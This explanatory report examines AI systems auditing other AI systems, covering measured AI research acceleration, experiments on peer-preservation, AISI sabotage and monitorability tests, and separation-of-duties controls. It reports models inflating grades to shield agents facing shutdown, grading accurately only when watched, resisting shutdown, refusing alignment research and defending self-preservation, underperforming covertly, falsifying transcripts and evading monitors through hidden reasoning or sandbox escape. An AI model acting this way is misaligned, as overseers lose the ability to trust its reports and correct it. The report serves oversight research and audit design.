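Such guesses have nevertheless informed safety decisions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal evidence that included a survey of 16 staff who used the model. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor record on surveys like this.

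### Twice as fast, or nearly

METR made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

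Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for their own work in informal polls. The available measures differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| What was measured | When | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Automatic count |
| Output with AI compared with none | March 2026 | 4 times as much | Median guess of 130 research staff |
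| Speed at one's own work | October 2026 | 12 times as fast | Emoji votes on Slack |
| Rate at which models improve | October 2026 | About 2 times as fast | METR's judgement from scores, records and interviews |

Anthropic itself calls the first figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Researchers can also work much faster without improving models at a similarly faster rate, if most of their extra experiments produce nothing useful.

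METR's figure is the most useful of these but far from precise. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, and gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

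METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Nobody can observe the 1.2, because there is no version of Anthropic working without Claude to compare against. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

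These decimals matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause. A company that measures its own acceleration therefore helps decide when its rule applies.

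In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version, considered that more likely too high than too low, and added that it was plausible the company had passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version would have come away too confident. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

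Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed from current models.

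The way a productivity gain is converted into an estimate of overall progress can matter as much as the measurement of the gain. Anthropic had estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times as much as it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough. If productivity really had risen fourfold, the company would be close to its threshold of doubled progress by Redwood's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's.

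METR avoided having Claude grade its own contribution, but it depended on Anthropic for the data. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where redactions mattered, but outsiders cannot redo the analysis. Anthropic says it plans to bring evaluators from several organisations into the company, give them access similar to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor figures such as the index.

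### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug

Test scores are less subjective than ratings or polls, but AI can affect them too. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence its own evaluation.

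Anthropic thought the risk was small because Opus 4.6 behaved much like earlier models that many people had used without signs of dangerous hidden goals, and because neither its abilities nor its alignment test results suggested that it would tamper with the software. This argument is partly circular, since some of the reassurance comes from the same kind of testing that the model helped repair. The experience with earlier models doesn't have this flaw, so the argument still has some force. It will get weaker as models become more capable and staff accept more code that they haven't fully understood, which Anthropic also raised as a concern.

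Scores can become less accurate even when the model has no bad intentions. Suppose a model should pass 70 of 100 tests, but five tests wrongly fail it and another five wrongly pass it. The errors cancel out, and it scores 70. Staff usually investigate failures, so they ask the model to look into those. It correctly repairs the five faulty tests, but nobody checks the wrong passes, and the score rises to 75, five points higher than it should be.

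If the tests measure a dangerous ability, the same habit makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. It would be more worrying if a fault made the model fail and the model didn't report it. Staff could detect some of these changes by running the old and new versions of the tests on an earlier model and checking by hand every test whose result changed.

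## Could a reviewing AI deliberately protect the AI it reviews?

AI models have misreported another model's results in experiments where an honest report would have led to that model being shut down. Nobody has shown that they do this in ordinary audits. This possibility matters because, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

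### Three reasons for the same false report

A reviewing AI colludes when it recognises a problem, reports something else, and does so to protect the system under review. Suppose the insurer's AI wrongly refused a burst-pipe claim, and the reviewer writes "correctly refused". The reviewer could have made the same mistake as the insurer's AI, or it could have been lenient. It colluded only if it recognised that the policy covered the damage and wrote otherwise to protect the insurer's AI.

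To narrow down the cause, the insurer could change the conditions and see whether the verdict changes.

| What the insurer changes | Shared error | Leniency | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks what the policy covers, without showing the refusal | Same mistake | Often the right answer | Right answer, unless the reviewer sees what the question is for |
| It announces that a bad result will shut the deployed system down | No change | Little change | More faults passed |

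Suppose the reviewer passes 10 of 100 faulty files when nothing depends on the result, and 25 when a bad result means the AI under review is shut down. Misreading the policy cannot explain the extra 15, because the files are the same. But the reviewer might just require stronger evidence before recommending something drastic, so this test works best on files whose faults are beyond doubt.

### Grading a model that faces shutdown

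In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of their tests involved shutdown settings or copying a model's files, but two grading tasks were closer to an audit. In one, the model summarises a year of financial data for another agent and gives a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines call for a C, which triggers the agent's shutdown. In the other, the model marks 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers designed to score below the pass mark.

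Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the models learned about their relationship with that agent from documents they read during the task (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). These documents included a trust score, which the researchers set at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 to represent a good, mixed or bad working relationship. The researchers measured score inflation against a baseline so that ordinary marking mistakes would not count as protection.

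All eight models protected the other agent in at least some tests, even when they recognised it as uncooperative. They did so more when the relationship was good, at rates of up to 99%. That figure is the highest rate across several kinds of behaviour, not an estimate of how often a reviewer would inflate a score in an audit.

Fortune reports that in some cases a model graded accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and fudged the scores when it thought they weren't. This difference is better evidence of collusion than an inflated grade alone, because a model that had misjudged the work would have no reason to grade differently when watched.

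Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task instead, saying that shutting down the other agent would be unethical. An open refusal is inconvenient, but it isn't collusion, because the staff know the grade is missing.

### Loyalty to AI, or reluctance to get anyone fired?

The results do not establish that models feel loyal to one another. Yujin Potter wrote on X that the team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation", according to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. The article also reports the criticism that the models may have recognised a simulation and responded to the experiment's setup. Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026) gives two other explanations. Models may have absorbed human attitudes to loyalty and survival from their training text, or extended a rule against causing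 harm to cover deleting another AI.

A later replication by other researchers gives some support to these more ordinary explanations. They replaced the agent with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score, and changed nothing else. Across four models, reviewers did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the person. The models may therefore be reluctant to end any colleague's job, as many human reviewers would be. A reviewer that knowingly inflates a grade out of pity still meets the definition of collusion and gives the insurer a false report.

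The replication covered five of the original models and mostly found, as before, that they gave more protection to agents that had been good colleagues. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, about as close as one could expect from 50 runs per condition. Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and when the original team reran that model with an unchanged setup, its results no longer matched the published ones either. The developer may have changed the model since then. An organisation therefore can't assume that last year's test of a reviewer still applies, even if the product has the same name.

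In 99% of the replication's transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its visible reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. This suggests that the model recognised what it was doing, though the published examples mostly concern copying files rather than grading. The evidence also depends on how GPT-4.1 mini, a small AI model, sorted the transcripts. One reader objected that the results were very hard to interpret without seeing the transcripts.

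A reviewer may also be protecting itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make shutdown decisions while evaluating themselves alone, evaluating themselves with another AI present, and evaluating the other AI. The second AI's presence raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Yang also found protection of the other AI, as a distinct behaviour, but the increases above are in self-protection. Some models overrode the shutdown strategically, some refused on principle and some complied fully. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figures may not apply to current models.

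### AISI's tests for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in tests that gave models other reasons to misbehave. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on changing, improving or monitoring an AI model. Some tasks resembled an audit, such as summarising how different versions of a model had performed or choosing a monitor to flag problems. In some scenarios the model under study was the assistant itself, which gave it a possible motive to do the job badly.

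An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People checked a subset of these, and all of those they checked were false alarms. In most of them, the assistant had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The researchers had no confirmed examples of sabotage to tune the grader on, so they could not easily measure how much it missed.

However, the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and that researchers should not train it away. Overall, they refused no more often when they were the model under study, although one would expect them to if they were defending themselves. The purpose of the research affected refusals much more.

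Opus 4.5 appears in both this study and Potter's, in slightly different versions. The results do not contradict each other, because Potter and colleagues gave the model a peer with a shared history and told it that the peer would be shut down. AISI's scenarios did not include that relationship. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

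The models are now old, but in November 2026 Shenoy and colleagues still wrote that current models do not appear to sabotage research of their own accord, but that some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

### Why a deliberate misreport is getting harder to catch

The most obvious place to catch a colluding reviewer is its visible reasoning, where it might write that the insurer should have paid the claim. But this evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

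One such property is the need to write down reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. For the best model tested earlier, the figure was about 6 minutes. These results concern mathematics rather than deception, but deciding to pass a faulty claim probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute problem.

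Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Monitors can also check an agent's actions. AISI tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with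 its safeguards off.

Giving a false audit verdict is simpler than escaping. A colluding reviewer could open the same files as an honest one and report a different verdict, so its actions might not look suspicious.

### When the reviewer knows it is being tested

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which uses the model's internal activity to judge whether the suspicion shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other recent models.

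cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

This problem is worse for collusion than for the other kinds of failure. A reviewer that misreads the flood exclusion should misread it in planted and real files alike, so the insurer can measure the error and correct for it. But one that recognises planted files could flag those and pass the real ones. Suppose it catches 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real ones, 2% of claims have a fault, and the false alarm rate is 5%. Correcting with the 80% catch rate, the insurer would estimate that about 0.9% of claims have a fault. That is less than half the true rate, yet the planted faults would make the report look well tested.

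There is no evidence that reviewing AIs deliberately protect the AIs they review today, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Alongside AISI's May 2026 report on oversight, Jordan Taylor of AISI gave the personal view that oversight seemed "pretty decent" at the time. But in the report, AISI expected much of that oversight to erode without effective intervention, and nothing in its December findings suggests that the trend will reverse by itself.

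### What if nobody mentions a shutdown?

Whether models protect one another in ordinary audits is unknown. In the grading experiments, each model was told what a low grade would lead to. The insurer's reviewer would normally get only a file and a checklist, with no history of working with the deployed system and no hint that anyone might switch it off. These differences could remove most of the effect. But a capable model might infer that a bad audit has consequences, and an agent with stored memories of months of work with the system would be in a situation closer to the experiments.

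Real investigations have not settled the question either. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, did not notice their AI analyst lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

A realistic experiment looks possible. When AISI ran ordinary coding tasks in its simulation, the models could barely tell the results from real use. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. A simulated audit of routine insurance claims would not have such high stakes to give it away.

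The insurer could take 200 files with planted faults and tell the reviewing AI, for a random half, that the result will decide whether the deployed system stays in use. With 100 files in each half, a difference in miss rates of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance. If the rates were the same, the directors would know that announcing the stakes had no large effect, but not whether the reviewer had inferred the stakes in the other half and protected the deployed system in both.

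## Which duties should be kept apart, and from whom?

A deployed system should not choose which of its own cases go to review, keep the only record of its work, maintain the software that checks it, or decide what happens to the findings. An organisation can give most of these duties to ordinary software or a few people at modest cost. Judging the cases is more expensive, so a related AI can reasonably help with it, as long as people check a random sample of its verdicts.

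### Separation of duties in accounting

Accountants commonly divide the handling of money into four duties: authorising a payment, holding the money, recording the payment, and reconciling the records with the bank statement. If one clerk at the insurer does all four, the clerk can approve a claim from an invented customer, send the money to a friend, record it as storm damage and confirm that the books balance. If someone else authorises payments, the clerk has to fool or recruit that person. If a third person reconciles the records, they will see any payment that appears on the bank statement but is missing from the books.

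The US Department of Commerce's *Accounting Principles and Standards Handbook* (2024) lists separation of duties as a separate control, alongside reconciliation and supervision. Separating duties can stop a bad payment before the money leaves, which fits the emphasis on preventive controls in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025).

David Clark and David Wilson adapted the idea to computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems mainly protected secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their data. In their model, staff can change important data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Each program adds an entry to a log that nobody can rewrite. Anyone who certifies a program is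 barred from running it.

The log and the rule about certifiers carry over easily to AI, but certification doesn't, because it assumes that someone can check a program once and trust it until it changes. An engineer can do that for a program that adds up payments, but nobody can certify that a language model will sort every future claim correctly. The insurer therefore has to keep checking how the model sorts claims after approving it.

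Clark and Wilson also recognised that separation fails when staff collude. They suggested choosing at random who performs a step, so that a dishonest employee cannot count on being paired with an accomplice. The insurer could likewise draw its reviewer at random from several models, but the draw makes no difference if they are all copies of one program. A copy that handles claims and a copy that audits them don't share a memory of the work, but they are still closer to one clerk than to two.

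### The self-review threat

Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the risk that people fail to judge their own earlier work properly. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, defines it to include earlier judgements and activities by the accountant or by anyone else in the same firm or employing organisation, if the accountant will rely on the results. Reassigning the work to a colleague in the same organisation therefore does not remove the threat.

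This is a useful precedent for AI, since a model from the same family is a bit like a colleague from the same firm. But the definition covers work by an "individual", which, read literally, excludes a program. If an AI keeps a company's books and an outside auditor uses the same AI to check them, no person has reviewed their own work, but the audit could repeat the AI's bookkeeping mistakes.

Accountants who find a threat above an acceptable level have to remove its cause, apply safeguards or turn down the work. To decide what is acceptable, they ask whether an impartial person who knew the relevant facts would probably reach the same conclusion. The insurer could use this test too. An impartial person who knew that one model had sorted and reviewed the claims would probably want some independent checks.

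The code also warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Its independence rules apply even when an audit firm sells or licenses software that performs a service for an audit client, so a firm cannot avoid them by having its program do the bookkeeping.

In a July staff publication, IESBA (2026) describes how features such as opacity, autonomy and speed can create or worsen ethical threats. Accountants remain responsible for their judgements however much of the work they automate. The board expects its next guidance on technology to cover AI. In the UK, CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) already covers autonomous agents. Responsibility gives a person a reason to be careful, but it does not separate any duties, and an accountant responsible for 10,000 verdicts may have signed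 them all off without reading any.

### Six duties in an AI review

The four accounting duties do not exactly fit an AI review, because the main thing to protect is the evidence about the system's work. Six duties matter here.

| Duty | Example at the insurer | What goes wrong if the deployed system or a close relative also does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Sorting a claim, or correcting it after a review | A reviewer that corrects claims becomes the author of work that the next review has to judge |
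| Writing the record | Logging which files the AI opened | The notes may omit photographs the AI never opened, and later reviewers rely on those notes |
| Choosing which cases to review | Picking 500 of the 10,000 claims | The system's confident mistakes may never reach a reviewer |
| Judging them | Deciding whether a refusal was right | The reviewer may be lenient or repeat the original misreading |
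| Maintaining the review tools | Changing the instructions, the cut-off or the test cases | One bad change, honest or not, affects every later verdict |
| Deciding what follows | Paying a customer or switching the system off | The system can rate a correct finding as minor and close the case |

Choosing which cases to review is the easiest duty to overlook. Suppose the deployed system sends the 500 claims it is least sure about to a perfect reviewer, who finds 60 wrong refusals. Another 140 wrong refusals are among the 9,500 claims that nobody reviewed. Directors who treat 60 as the total will miss more than two-thirds of the 200 wrong refusals. If they apply the reviewed claims' 12% error rate to all 10,000 claims, they will estimate 1,200 wrong refusals, six times the true number.

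A random sample of 500 would contain only about 10 wrong refusals, but scaling it up gives the right total of 200, with a range of roughly 100 to 370. The insurer can review both sets of claims, using the uncertain ones to find mistakes and the random ones to estimate the total. A random number generator can choose the sample, so this separation takes almost no extra work.

Ordinary software can also log each file the agent opens and each command it runs, and store the log where the agent cannot edit it. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators had to work out which transcript entries the agents had falsified, and such a log would have made that easier. The agent can still write notes, but reviewers should not have to rely on them to establish what it did.

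A related model can propose changes to the review tools, as long as a person approves each one. People should also decide how to act on the findings when the stakes are high, for example when the insurer might switch the system off. A fixed rule is enough for routine cases. If a reviewer finds that the policy covers the damage, the claim goes back to staff, and the deployed system cannot close it.

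Staff can have conflicts of interest too. A claims manager whose bonus depends on fast settlement should not set the reviewer's cut-off, even if no AI is involved in that choice. AI control researchers, who study how to use AI safely even if it may be working against its operators, likewise advise against making a capable, untrusted model the sole judge of its own work.

### How much separation is enough?

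Each degree of separation reduces some of the four failures but not others. These judgements come mostly from tests of single steps in a review, so they are less certain for a whole review.

| Reviewer | Leniency | Shared error | Altered evidence | Deliberate protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation | Removes most self-attribution bias but little self-preference | No help | No help | Little help | Processing the transcript again |
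| Another model from the same developer | Some help | A little help | No help | Unknown | Running and testing a second model |
| Another developer's model | More help | Some help, but errors still overlap | No help by itself | Unknown | A second contract, and customers' data goes to another company |
| A person who opens the files | Helps, unless the person defers to the AI | Often helps | Helps if the person collects new evidence | Helps against AI collusion, but people may protect colleagues | About ten minutes a file |
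| An outside body | Helps if it does not rely on a related AI | Helps on the same condition | Helps if it can demand other records | Reduces the organisation's own motive to hide problems | Fees, time and access to confidential data |

No AI reviewer in the table solves the problem of altered evidence, so the insurer would often do better to spend money on phoning customers or keeping original documents than on a second or third model.

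Some rows do not improve on the one above in every respect. An outside body is separate from the organisation, but it may use the organisation's AI. A reader of the report by Wijk and colleagues objected that they had analysed the transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The reader accepted that this might be fine now, but thought the method would "fail catastrophically" if models really were scheming together. The objection is fair, and it would apply equally to an auditor who used the same method but had no financial ties to OpenAI.

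A sensible minimum for routine work is a new conversation, a log the deployed system can't edit, and a random sample that people read. A model from another developer is worth adding when it is about as capable as the first reviewer. The joint-miss formula shows that a weak one may add little. The insurer should involve an outside body when its managers have a strong interest in the answer, as they would if thousands of wrong refusals could lead to a fine.

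### What the rules require

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for years, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on checking such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get changes made. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

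According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance puts less emphasis on the independence of model validators. Regulators now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. This is reasonable, since a separate department that approves everything is useless. But an outsider can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review, so a bank could have trouble showing that its validators were objective.

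The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act against unlawful or unsafe practices. A footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, including language models, so the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that predicts defaults but not a language model that a bank uses to review that model. Banks have to work out suitable controls for excluded systems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same change, and the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

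Two parts of the guidance would still help designers of AI reviews. Regulators advise banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, because their errors can be correlated. They also advise comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. That comparison needs care, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

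The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, along with a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. IESBA's *Technology Working Group* page records that FRC staff presented both to the ethics board that September. Central approval separates the people who check a tool from the audit teams that use it, much as Clark and Wilson separated certifying a program from running it. But the FRC found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality, so they could tell that a tool had passed a check before use but not whether it made audits better or worse.

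Participants in discussions held by the board that sets international auditing standards (IAASB, 2026) expected AI agents eventually to run audits from start to finish, and called human oversight "non-negotiable". That requirement doesn't settle what the human would see. An audit partner who gets only the agent's summary is in the same position as the claims manager who signs off a review without opening the files.

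The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further for the largest AI developers, requiring those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise. It gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

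These rules cover money and access but not which AI the auditor uses. An auditor could have the developer's model read the documents and still meet the independence requirements in the audit clause. The auditor must describe its method, though, so a careful reader might find out about this.

The audit is also narrow in that it checks whether companies comply with their own safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer could promise to have each new model reviewed by the previous one, keep that promise and pass that part of the audit. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and could object to the arrangement there.

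The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that has to hire an auditor, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity from a critical audit may matter more. New York also passed an audit requirement, but dropped it after negotiations that, according to the NYU centre, industry heavily influenced.

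### Terms for outside investigators

An annual compliance audit might not explain a serious incident. So far, developers have invited outsiders to investigate such incidents and agreed the terms with them. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic over the attacks during cybersecurity tests allows much more time than OpenAI's six-day limit.

METR has argued for still wider access. In July 2026, it set out which questions an outside investigation should answer, what access it might need and how investigators should share the results. The questions include what happened and why training produced a model that would do it. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to use AI to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

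Eight weeks with a broad set of transcripts may be enough to establish what the models did, but it is less likely to establish why, because transcripts do not show which part of training encouraged the behaviour. An experiment that removes training data may require the developer to retrain a model, which is slow and expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and accepts that investigators can publish basic facts sooner if the investigation is narrower.

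Investigators also need freedom to publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic has allowed that at least once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had given METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. This is some evidence that reviewers can still criticize a company that cooperates with them, though companies may accept criticism of a report more readily than criticism of their conduct in an incident.

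According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before they published theirs. This form of separation is easy and useful, because two accounts written separately can reveal disagreements that a joint report would hide. But the investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans to fix the problem, so OpenAI kept the last of the six duties, deciding what follows, and no outsider assessed how well it did so.

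### Can outsiders do the job?

One objection to outside review is that outsiders know too little. They may not understand the software, and a company has good reasons not to show them everything. The insurer's own staff know about the unwritten rule on burst pipes, which an outside auditor could easily mistake for an error.

This is a good reason to involve insiders, but not to leave them in charge of the whole review. Staff can explain how the system works and what its rules mean, while an outsider chooses the sample and writes the conclusions. Rules can also give outsiders some of the access they need. Illinois requires developers to open their files to an auditor, and having the auditor read them on site protects many of the developers' secrets. Expertise is harder to obtain because few people have investigated large groups of agents. For some years, the best available outsiders may be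 people who used to work for the developers or who hope to work with them again.

### When two vendors sell the same model

The insurer could buy its claims sorter from one company and its review software from another, then discover that both run on the same model. That model would be checking its own work in a new conversation, despite the separate vendors.

The insurer can address part of this by contract, requiring each vendor to name the underlying model and version and to give notice before changing either. It can also ask whether the developer trained one model on the other's outputs, though the vendor may not know. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators warn that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a vendor's product.

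If vendors will not answer, the insurer can test both systems with planted faults. If both miss almost exactly the same faults, the insurer should treat them as one reviewer, even if the brands differ. A low correlation between their errors is more useful than a vendor's assurance that the models are unrelated, because models with no known link can also make correlated errors. The insurer has to repeat the test when either model changes, so the result is much less useful if a vendor updates its product without notice.

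### What people should read

People cannot read every claim, and separation of duties doesn't require them to. At ten minutes each, rereading all 10,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. Reading the 650 claims flagged by the reviewer in the earlier example, plus a random sample of 200, would take about 140 hours, less than a month's work.

In that time, the insurer would find up to 160 of the 200 wrong refusals and could roughly estimate the total without relying on any AI. It would still miss most of the other 40. If it had to compensate every wrongly refused customer, it could send the remaining files to a different developer's model and have people read the ones that model flags. That would catch some of the 40, but at a 5% false alarm rate people would also have to read more than 450 correctly decided claims, which would take about two weeks.

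The staff who do this reading need enough time for it. A manager could cut the work to 28 hours by allowing two minutes a file, but staff would then probably agree with the AI more often simply because they had no time to find reasons to disagree.
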